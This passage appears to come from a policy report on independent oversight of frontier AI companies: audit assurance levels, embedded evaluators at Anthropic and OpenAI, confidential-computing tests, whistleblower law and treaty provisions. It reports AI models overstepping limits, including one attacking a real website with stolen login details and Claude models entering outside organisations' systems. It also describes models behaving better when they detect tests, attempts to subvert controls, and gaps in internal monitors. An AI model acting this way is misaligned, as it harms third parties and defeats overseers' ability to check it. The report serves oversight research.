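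Confidential documents can also change a conclusion. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read that version and calculated from one indicator that research was going 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

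### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors assess a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risk across the whole organisation. At AAL-3 they make even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they can rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

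Higher levels of assurance require more evidence. For a basic audit of one system, the company's own documents and a version of the model to test may be enough. A company-wide audit also requires information about training processes and the allocation of computing power, records of how managers made safety decisions, and interviews with staff. To rule out deception, auditors would presumably have to check all of this against sources the company does not control.

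They also need more time, and recent projects give a rough idea of how much. METR's monitoring test took one person three weeks and covered part of one system. Its study of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An AAL-2 audit would have to answer many questions of that size, which would probably take a team months. At AAL-4, auditors might have to stay indefinitely, because a company could change its conduct after they left.

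Test results go out of date so quickly that a long audit may be obsolete by the time it ends. Brundage and colleagues would therefore reserve deep periodic reviews for matters that change slowly, such as governance. They would repeat reviews after major releases and incidents, and use automated monitoring for systems that change quickly.

A deciding body would have more reason than an ordinary customer to worry about deception, because it would be asking companies for evidence that could get them shut down. AAL-4 suits such a body best, but nobody can yet provide it.

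### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, published a detailed design for such assessments in September 2026. They organised it around seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle in advance.

| Design question | Options | What they recommend |
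|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, model alignment | All three as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, on a par with the company's own risk assessors |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it happen? | At the developer's choice, periodically, after events, or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
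| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all of them beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody, a senior employee, the board, a government | A senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body |

The first priority area is monitoring agents that work inside the company. Evaluators would ask which activity the monitors cover, how reliably they detect harm, and whether someone reviews their alerts in time. Overall figures can mislead. For example, OpenAI reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

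Limits on what agents can do matter when monitoring fails. To test them, evaluators would try to break out of the company's sandboxes and check whether agents can obtain passwords, data or computing power that their tasks do not require. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested these limits.

The third area is alignment, during training and in use. Evaluators would test saved copies of a model and examine whether its training rewards bad behaviour. They could also review the company's own tests. Anthropic's automated alignment tests missed severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, which was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

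The quarterly reports would explain the findings, the evidence for them, the remaining uncertainties and any advice the company had not yet followed. The company could redact sensitive details, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and disclose whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A body that had to decide every week, as in Buterin's design, could be relying on a report that was three months old, so the evaluators would need permission to warn it between reports.

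### What companies have promised and begun

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also links to a post by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have started hosting evaluators.

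On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that the company has no veto over their conclusions.

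Anthropic has a right to redact, and used it extensively in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

The Accenture arrangement is weaker on independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. On the day of that announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published its condition that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture may find that condition hard to meet because it is a consultancy that helps businesses adopt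 AI.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and the research groups Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

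Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce, one of the assessors, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

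Restrictions on access could limit what the pilots can find. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

Under Transluce's agreement, its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish any results about such models. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For an international body deciding on a pause, this restriction matters more than the missing Slack messages, because the body would have no right to see the findings about the kind of model most relevant to its decision.

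### Keeping secrets on both sides

Companies in other industries show inspectors valuable secrets without letting them take copies. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable office provided by the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts study the other side's source code on a secured computer and may not take copies away, and the host logs every visit. Charnock and colleagues propose similar rules for AI companies, under which evaluators would use company-owned devices and have only the access their tasks require.

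Confidentiality agreements protect the information evaluators remember. A cooling-off period can stop evaluators from joining a competitor soon afterwards. For one year after leaving their jobs, certain senior bank examiners in the US may not accept pay from a bank they supervised.

The host can also control what information outsiders take away. When researchers use sensitive health records, staff often screen every result before release. An AI company could screen evaluators' notes in the same way, but it would then learn which suspicions they were pursuing. Giving the notes to an independent custodian would avoid that.

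Evaluators also have secrets to protect, chiefly their test questions. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the resulting scores would exaggerate the model's safety or skill. OpenAI's staff worried about this with their own model when they replaced a public hacking benchmark with a private one. The risk is greater for outside evaluators because the developer they are testing is the one that could misuse the questions. Transluce may run some of its own tests at OpenAI, but OpenAI provides the devices and infrastructure. The European Commission can order a developer to switch off logging during an evaluation, but it would have to trust the company to comply.

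The developer wants to keep its weights secret from the evaluator, which in turn doesn't want the developer to see its tests. A secure room at the company's offices protects the weights but not the tests.

### How a confidential-computing evaluation works

Confidential computing could in principle protect both. It uses processors that encrypt an area of memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Each processor also contains a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which program the processor has loaded.

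1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the tests, score the answers and output only certain results. Both inspect the code and compute its hash.
2. The operator of the machine starts the program in the protected memory, and the processor signs an attestation that includes the program's hash.
3. Each side verifies the signature with the manufacturer and compares the hash with the one they agreed on. If someone has changed the program, the hashes differ and the evaluation stops.
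4. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and releases the key only to the verified program. The evaluator does the same with the tests.
5. The program computes hashes of the weights and the tests, then runs the model on the questions.
6. It outputs the agreed results, such as the number of tasks completed in each category, together with the three hashes and a signature. It then erases everything else.

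The weights and the questions are together only inside the protected memory, so nobody sees both. The developer can also limit the size of the output. A frontier model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a page of scores could not contain a usable copy.

The hashes prove which model the program tested, but not that the company uses the same model elsewhere. To prove that, the company would have to publish the hash of the model it releases, or its production servers would have to produce attestations too. OpenAI points out in its guidance on trustworthy evaluations that the software that gives a model its tools and memory can considerably change the model's performance, so the processor should attest that software as well.

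The technology is not yet reliable enough to base a decision about a pause on. In 2025 several academic teams defeated this kind of protection with cheap devices attached to a server's memory. That weakness is serious when the developer owns the server and can easily tamper with it. Large models also run on many processors at once, so the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them.

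Secrecy can also make scores hard to interpret. A score might be low because the model refused, because a tool broke, or because the model cheated in a way the scoring program did not recognise. Evaluators usually find the cause by reading transcripts. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood worked through roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the investigation grew from two planned days on site to six. Nobody can do that work if only totals leave the protected memory, but releasing the transcripts may reveal the test questions to the developer.

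An international body would also have to trust keys issued by companies under US jurisdiction, because the main makers of these processors are American. China might not accept an attestation that relies on those keys, and US officials would probably distrust one from a Chinese manufacturer. At present, confidential computing is most useful for narrow, automatically scored tests, and everything else is better done in secure rooms.

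### A test in February 2027

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 15 March 2027 and claims that the model does not try to leave its sandbox when it cannot complete a task. A deciding body wants an independent test before the release. Real assessments have run into most of the difficulties this test would face.

On Monday 1 February, the body sends its request, specifying the claim, the model version and the access the evaluators need, including a copy of the model without safeguards, saved copies from training and logs of internal use. A week later, the parties sign an agreement and the developer records the model's hash. Testing is due to begin on Wednesday 10 February and last three weeks.

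Late access could be the first failure. If the company's security checks on the evaluators last until 24 February, one week of testing remains, whether or not the delay is deliberate. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI must approve each staff member beforehand and decides whether to grant any further access the team requests. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The body could go further by agreeing from the start that late access postpones the deadline and that an unfinished test does not count as a pass.

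The company may also keep training the model after the evaluators have tested it. If it adds a round of training on 1 March, the version it releases two weeks later will have a different hash from the one they tested. The change might be trivial, or it might have made the model more willing to break rules to finish a task, so the evaluators would have to repeat at least their most important tests on the new version. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave the evaluators transcripts but no means of querying even the original model.

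Evaluators who test the right model could still get a wrong result if it behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. It might make no escape attempts, for example, because it has detected that the situation is artificial. Evaluators can make the tests more realistic by replaying tasks from the company's own work, and can look for signs of evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning and activations. Their best check is probably the log of internal use. If the log shows that the model left its sandbox while helping an engineer, that would outweigh tests that found no escape attempts. But a log with no such incidents would be inconclusive, since the model might also treat ordinary work as a possible test.

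The evaluators finish on 3 March and send the developer a draft on 5 March so that it can correct factual errors. Publication is due on 12 March, three days before the release. After seeing the draft, the developer could demand that the evidence be removed, or invoke a clause like the one that forbids Transluce to publish results about internal models. An exit clause, which Charnock and colleagues mention as one way to reassure developers, could let the developer withdraw before publication.

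Letting an outside evaluator review a company's redactions is a partial remedy. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, reading the unredacted text and assessing whether the stated reasons for the redactions were sound. Readers can then learn whether a trusted outsider found the redactions reasonable, but they still can't see the missing evidence. The deciding body would do better to require, as a condition of the test, a full report for its own cleared staff and a public version with the company's redactions.

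### The companies' security objections

Access creates real risks. Hurel and colleagues sort them into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities by someone who studies its answers
- tampering with the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the evaluation has ended

They match these risks against six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, and recommend protections for each. The protections include access that expires and permissions limited to the task.

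Google supported the project, and its participants included staff of frontier companies. Those companies have an incentive to list many dangers, because each one can justify giving evaluators less access. Still, the report treats outside evaluation as essential and tries to make it safe through common terms for access, shared security practices and regular revision as threats change. Its severity ratings are indicative and come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The report also leaves out access by government regulators, so it gives a body deciding on access a good set of precautions but no guidance on how much access to demand.

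Evaluators have had security problems. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. OpenAI described another case, in which a misconfiguration left the test environment for an outside evaluation of its models open to the internet. A model attacked a real website with the same address as the fictional target. The security firm Irregular later investigated and concluded that the model had also obtained and used login details for the site.

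These cases are a reason for evaluators to work carefully, more than a reason to keep them out. Developers have made the same mistake with their own test environments, as Anthropic did when Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Working on site reduces the danger, because evaluators don't need login details that work over the internet and the company can monitor its own devices. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators under a strict cooling-off period may be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than the company's own employees, who may be free to join one immediately.

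Anthropic gave a different reason for its redactions in November. It wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which might make the technology advance faster and leave less time for safety work. This is a good argument against publishing training methods, but a weaker one against showing them to a few evaluators, since METR had already seen the evidence. It applies more to an international body than to those evaluators, but less than to publication, because some of the body's staff would come from countries with competing developers. The body could address this concern by having a small team inspect the methods on site and report only what the methods imply about the danger.

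Companies also fear embarrassment and lawsuits. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order an evaluator to hand over its files. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators notify the developer of any such demand and ask the court for confidential treatment, but they concede that developers will have to accept much of this risk, since an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would be worthless. Companies that refuse a voluntary assessment avoid the risk, an advantage they would lose if the law required every frontier developer to be assessed.

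## How could employees bring evidence to an international body?

Outside evaluators see only what their agreement with a developer allows. The developer's employees see much of the rest through their work, so they could tell an international body things that no test would reveal.

### What employees know

If a company uses a powerful model only internally, evaluators who have never heard of it cannot ask to test it, but the engineers who trained it know that it exists. Employees may also know about suppressed results. If a company runs a test five times and reports only the most reassuring run, evaluators who repeat the test may get a similar score and never learn about the other four runs. Employees can also expose false declarations. For example, a company might formally declare to an inspecting body that a data centre only serves customers, when a technician there has seen training runs.

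*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies who would know about each kind of violation. Researchers and engineers could notice a false account of how their own model was trained or tested. A hidden data centre would involve many more people, including builders, security guards, chip suppliers and accountants. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, so a company concealing a project of that size might need hundreds of people to keep quiet. It could reduce that number by restricting the project to a small, loyal group, and automating AI research could reduce it further.

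### The resignations of autumn 2026

Some employees have already gone public. Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

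Hubinger's reply is useful evidence because he still worked for Anthropic and the admission went against the company's interests. A deciding body can learn from it that senior staff are worried, but not why or about which model. The posts, as Fortune reports them, contain no model name, test result or document that an inspector could ask to see.

David Robinson left OpenAI within a month of Coxon's announcement. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he led the safety reports for 12 product launches. He had probably seen results that the published reports left out. His essay in The Atlantic on 3 October was about the company's culture, which he called broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic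 failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. One of his examples, the break-in at Hugging Face, had been public since July. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

A deciding body could treat the essay as a reason to ask how OpenAI judges that a model is ready for release. To learn what Robinson knew about a particular launch, it would have to interview him privately, and he would need to know that OpenAI could not sue him for answering. Many of those details should not appear in a magazine, where rivals and attackers could read them.

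People can lose their jobs for sharing such details privately. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report from 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. It did not say what the information was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers were exposing a danger.

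### What the law protects

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it concerns and who receives it. The law also has to offer a remedy, such as compensation, if the employer retaliates anyway.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced |
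|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, former staff and job applicants | Employees and independent contractors |
| Subjects | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, failure to respond to a serious danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology |
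| Recipients | State Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | The company, national authorities and EU bodies; the public under strict conditions | Regulators, the US Attorney General, Congress and managers |
| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, and attorney's fees | Compensation and interim relief, with the burden of proof on the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
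| Is a confidential report to an international body protected? | No | Only if the body belongs to the EU | No |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that its whistleblower provisions apply to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address certain serious risks. An engineer without such duties who finds a hidden model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports to government agencies about suspected violations of the law.

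SB 53 also sets a high threshold for what employees can report. According to the news organisation CalMatters, an employee who uses a company's internal channel must believe in good faith that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) puts the threshold for such a risk at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that often deceives its users might not meet that threshold.

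Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists the permitted recipients under SB 53 as the Attorney General, federal authorities and internal compliance officers. The law would therefore not have protected the three OpenAI researchers for telling an outside safety organisation, however serious the information was. It does more for people who report internally. The company must update them every month on its investigation and send summaries to its directors every quarter (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). Luskin (2025) argues that the law is inadequate for whistleblowers but welcomes the secure channel and the duty to inform employees of their rights.

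European law covers more people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites Recital 172 of the AI Act, which extends the EU's existing whistleblower protection to people who report infringements of the Act. The AI Office opened an encrypted channel that accepts anonymous reports in November 2025, and protection against retaliation for reporting began to apply in August 2026.

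The directive covers only breaches of EU law, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models still in testing. However, an employee who reports an unreleased model needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the report falls within the rules. Someone who works in Dublin can enforce these rights in a local court, but an employee in San Francisco who reports to the AI Office would probably find them much harder to use against an American employer.

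The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. A confidential report to an international body is neither a public disclosure nor a report to an EU authority, so neither protection covers it.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if their company has broken no law. But like SB 53, it would cover only reports made inside the company or to American authorities.

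### Laws that could punish an informant

An informant's evidence will often include trade secrets. US federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This immunity doesn't cover disclosure to an international inspector, so the company could sue the informant, and prosecutors could bring charges of theft, which carries up to ten years in prison. The maximum rises to fifteen years if the informant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors could argue this more easily if the international body shared its evidence with its member states.

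Whether export controls apply depends on what the informant hands over. An informant could probably report without a licence that a company trained a second model in August and did not declare it, because that statement contains no technology. Sharing model weights, training code or the details of a new cyberattack might require a licence, even if they never leave the US. A person who deliberately breaks these rules can face up to 20 years in prison.

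Classified information is the riskiest kind for an employee to disclose. A developer could hold it if the company works for the armed forces or if a government classifies information about what a model can do. American employees can take such information to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but they could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act for giving it to a foreign body. The EU whistleblower directive leaves classified information to other rules. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security and interests, which could include an AI company's test results.

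Today an employee's safest option would be to report to a domestic authority, such as California's Attorney General, and hope that it passes the evidence to the international body. This protects the employee but lets the home government decide what the body learns.

### What moved 30 whistleblowers to report

A change in the law would help only if employees then came forward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks for patterns in whistleblowing cases from other industries. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, recording details from interviews, news reports and academic work.

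At least 26 of the 30 people seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least ten had a grudge, and eight had a financial motive, although few could have claimed an official reward. Their reasons for hesitating were harder to establish, but at least 14 had worried about their social standing, 13 had feared retaliation and 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Their fears were reasonable, since between 17 and 20 of them suffered retaliation and at least four received death threats.

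Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their own organisation, but at least 25 eventually went to an outsider. This suggests an international body would often hear from people whose company had already ignored them. At least 20 made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick for a fraud investigation, but an AI company may release several new models in a year.

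The sample contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show how they differ from colleagues who stayed silent. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of those four later lost it. The sample probably understates the demand for anonymity, because anonymous informants seldom become famous. The findings about moral motives and about turning to outsiders are more reliable, since they match earlier studies that did not focus on famous cases.

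Beri and Baker studied how to attract tips and did not examine in detail how offices process them. They cite figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. By one estimate, 30 to 50 staff sift the tips, or roughly 500 to 800 tips each. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so an AI body would have far fewer insiders to hear from than the SEC does. But an online form open to everyone would also attract rumours and grievances from people with no inside knowledge.

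The study's ten recommendations include a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who face violence, secure anonymous reporting and enough staff to read the reports. Another suggestion is an advice service, which would be particularly useful in AI. An employee who has seen a worrying test result may not know whether it breaks any rule, or that telling the wrong person could be a crime.

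### Who would pay for rewards

Beri and Baker also recommend paying whistleblowers, as the SEC does. The SEC awards them between 10 and 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and pays them from a fund of collected penalties. Baker and colleagues report that awards came to about $600 million in 2023, so the penalties behind them must have totalled at least $2 billion.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act offers such rewards, and applying the same percentages to their fines would produce very small awards under one and very large awards under the other. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000, which is little for someone risking a career at a leading AI company. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Under the AI Act, 10% of the maximum fine against Google's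 parent company would be more than €900 million.

A body that controls permission to run computers might not impose fines, and refusing permission raises no money. It could finance a reward fund through contributions from its members or a fee for each permission, and base payments on what informants lose. If a researcher who earns $1 million a year could not find similar work for five years, the fund would pay $5 million, so $100 million would cover 20 such cases.

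Scher and colleagues leave rewards out of their draft treaty because governments might see them as paying citizens to turn against their own countries. Governments might accept compensation for lost income and legal costs more readily than a bounty. Either way, the body should pay only after confirming the information independently, so that people cannot profit from inventing a violation.

### Visits by all relevant staff

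An employee under surveillance cannot safely use even an encrypted website, because the employer may control the computer or have a camera behind the desk. Baker and colleagues propose in-person visits instead. The inspecting body would secure a building near the company's offices, and the company would have to send relevant employees there regularly. Each visit would last the same length of time, whether or not the employee had anything to report, so that visits would not reveal who had informed on the company.

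The company might leave its best-informed people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could check the list against published research and social media, and ask visitors questions that only someone in that job could answer. An impostor could also reveal the deception during the visit.

Many employees would not know what their company had declared, so the design includes a way for them to check:

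1. The company puts its declarations on a computer in the building, including training code and a record of how it divides computing power among projects.
2. The inspectors compute a hash of the files to confirm that they match what the company declared elsewhere.
3. An employee reads the parts that concern their own work. Representatives of the company and the inspectors supervise, but neither can see the screen.
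4. The employee speaks privately with an inspector and can report anything that is wrong.

To protect the company's secrets, both sides agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask and how much employees may tell them. The company can then ask its staff whether the inspectors kept to the agreement. But a manager who may ask employees what the inspector said can also press them about their own answers.

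One interview room could handle visits from 600 employees. If each came for half an hour every three months, their 2,400 visits a year would take 1,200 hours, or 200 working days at six hours a day. Including everyone in the supply chain would be much harder, since the chipmaker TSMC alone has around 100,000 employees.

Three months is a long time for an employee with urgent information to wait for a scheduled visit, and an unscheduled one would attract attention. Randomizing the order of visits would help when several people know the same secret, because one of them is likely to visit soon, though that person must still be willing to talk. If ten people know about a hidden model and each visits in a random week out of every 13, the chance that at least one of them visits is about 55% in any given week and about 81% within two weeks.

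### The whistleblower article in a draft treaty

The visits rely on secrecy to protect informants, whereas a draft treaty from November 2025 would rely on law. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the draft to stop countries from developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The US and China would lead the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would check that members comply.

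Article X protects anyone who in good faith provides credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, such as hidden chips, prohibited training or a false declaration. Unlike the EU directive, it also covers reports of activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction but break no rule. It protects contractors, suppliers and public officials as well as employees. It also protects family members and close associates who help the informant or are in danger because of the disclosure.

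Member states would have to protect informants from dismissal, blacklisting, threats, visa cancellation and imprisonment. Confidentiality agreements could not stop a protected disclosure. Informants could report to the technical body or to any member state, anonymously if they wished. Member states would also offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

The asylum provision has precedents. A 1949 US law allowed up to 100 defectors a year to enter with their immediate families, and a 1992 US law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. The drafters acknowledge that the 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment or a supplement to cover AI whistleblowers clearly.

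The draft treaty has a serious flaw in how it protects informants. One paragraph of Article X allows the technical body to reveal an informant's identity only when strictly necessary, but another requires it to give the US and China everything it receives, without filtering. If a Chinese researcher reported a secret project that the Chinese government had ordered, the technical body would have to send the report to that government. Even without the researcher's name, the details could identify them. The treaty needs to explicitly exempt informants' reports from the sharing requirement.

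### False tips, planted informants and espionage charges

A false tip to an international body could do more harm than one in finance, because a mistaken pause might stop every developer at once. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If they succeed often, companies expect punishment whatever they do and have less reason to comply. Regular visits make false tips easier to detect, because inspectors can ask an informant's colleagues the same question without revealing that anyone has made an accusation. The treaty's anonymous channel gives inspectors less information for checking a tip, unless they can send the informant follow-up questions.

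Companies and governments could also plant informants. A developer that has fallen behind might benefit from a pause, so it might encourage someone inside a rival company to invent a violation. Inspectors could expose that lie by checking the place or record the person named, but a loyal employee who falsely denies a violation gives them nothing specific to check. The visits are therefore better at uncovering violations than at ruling them out. Planted informants might also try to learn what the body already suspects, which is a good reason to ask everyone the same questions.

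Neither design can fully hide an informant when only a few people know the secret. If four people saw a suppressed result and an inspector asks for it by name the next day, the company has four suspects. The inspector could instead request all results from that month as part of a routine check, though this may take longer.

Informants may not be safe even after they leave their country. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear site in Dimona, described its secret weapons work to a British newspaper. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, seized him and took him back to Israel, where a court convicted him of treason and espionage. He spent 18 years in prison. The treaty would give someone in his position a right to protection, but only in member countries willing to defy his government. Members could respond to mistreatment with sanctions, but the council that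 decides on sanctions would initially consist of the US and China, so each would help judge complaints against itself.

The secure visits handle espionage laws better because the company and its government agree to them in advance, so an employee who answers only the agreed questions is making an authorised disclosure. Anything beyond those questions is unprotected, and a government that wanted to hide a violation could keep them narrow. The treaty would protect a wider range of disclosures by forbidding the prosecution of informants, but a member's prosecutors could still bring charges unless that member changed its own law.

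In the US, Congress could extend the trade-secret immunity to cover disclosures to the body and exempt reports of violations from export controls. Employees could then tell the body that a hidden model exists and where to find the records. The weights and technical files would stay at the company, where inspectors could examine them.

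## What can be done with findings too dangerous to circulate?

An informant can report that a hidden model exists without giving an attacker anything to use. Findings such as a new way to break encryption or a recipe for a pathogen are harder to report safely, because they would help attackers if they spread. The more harm such a finding could do, the stronger it is as evidence for a pause, but the more damage it would cause if the body deciding on the pause leaked it.

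The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the finding. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, through carelessness, theft or intent. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 10% with five people, 55% with 40, and 98% with 200, or four people from each of 50 member states. Real leaks are not independent, since one hacked server could expose everybody's copy. Even so, few developers would want to send such a finding to every delegation.

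A dangerous finding is also at risk if it stays with its developer. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. An international body that also held the finding would be adding to an existing risk.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Most secure connections on the internet have relied on two families of mathematical methods, RSA and elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so the US standards institute, NIST, has issued replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that depend on different mathematics. Governments and companies were already moving to them when AI models became good at finding weaknesses in encryption.

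Some early results were harmless enough to publish. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

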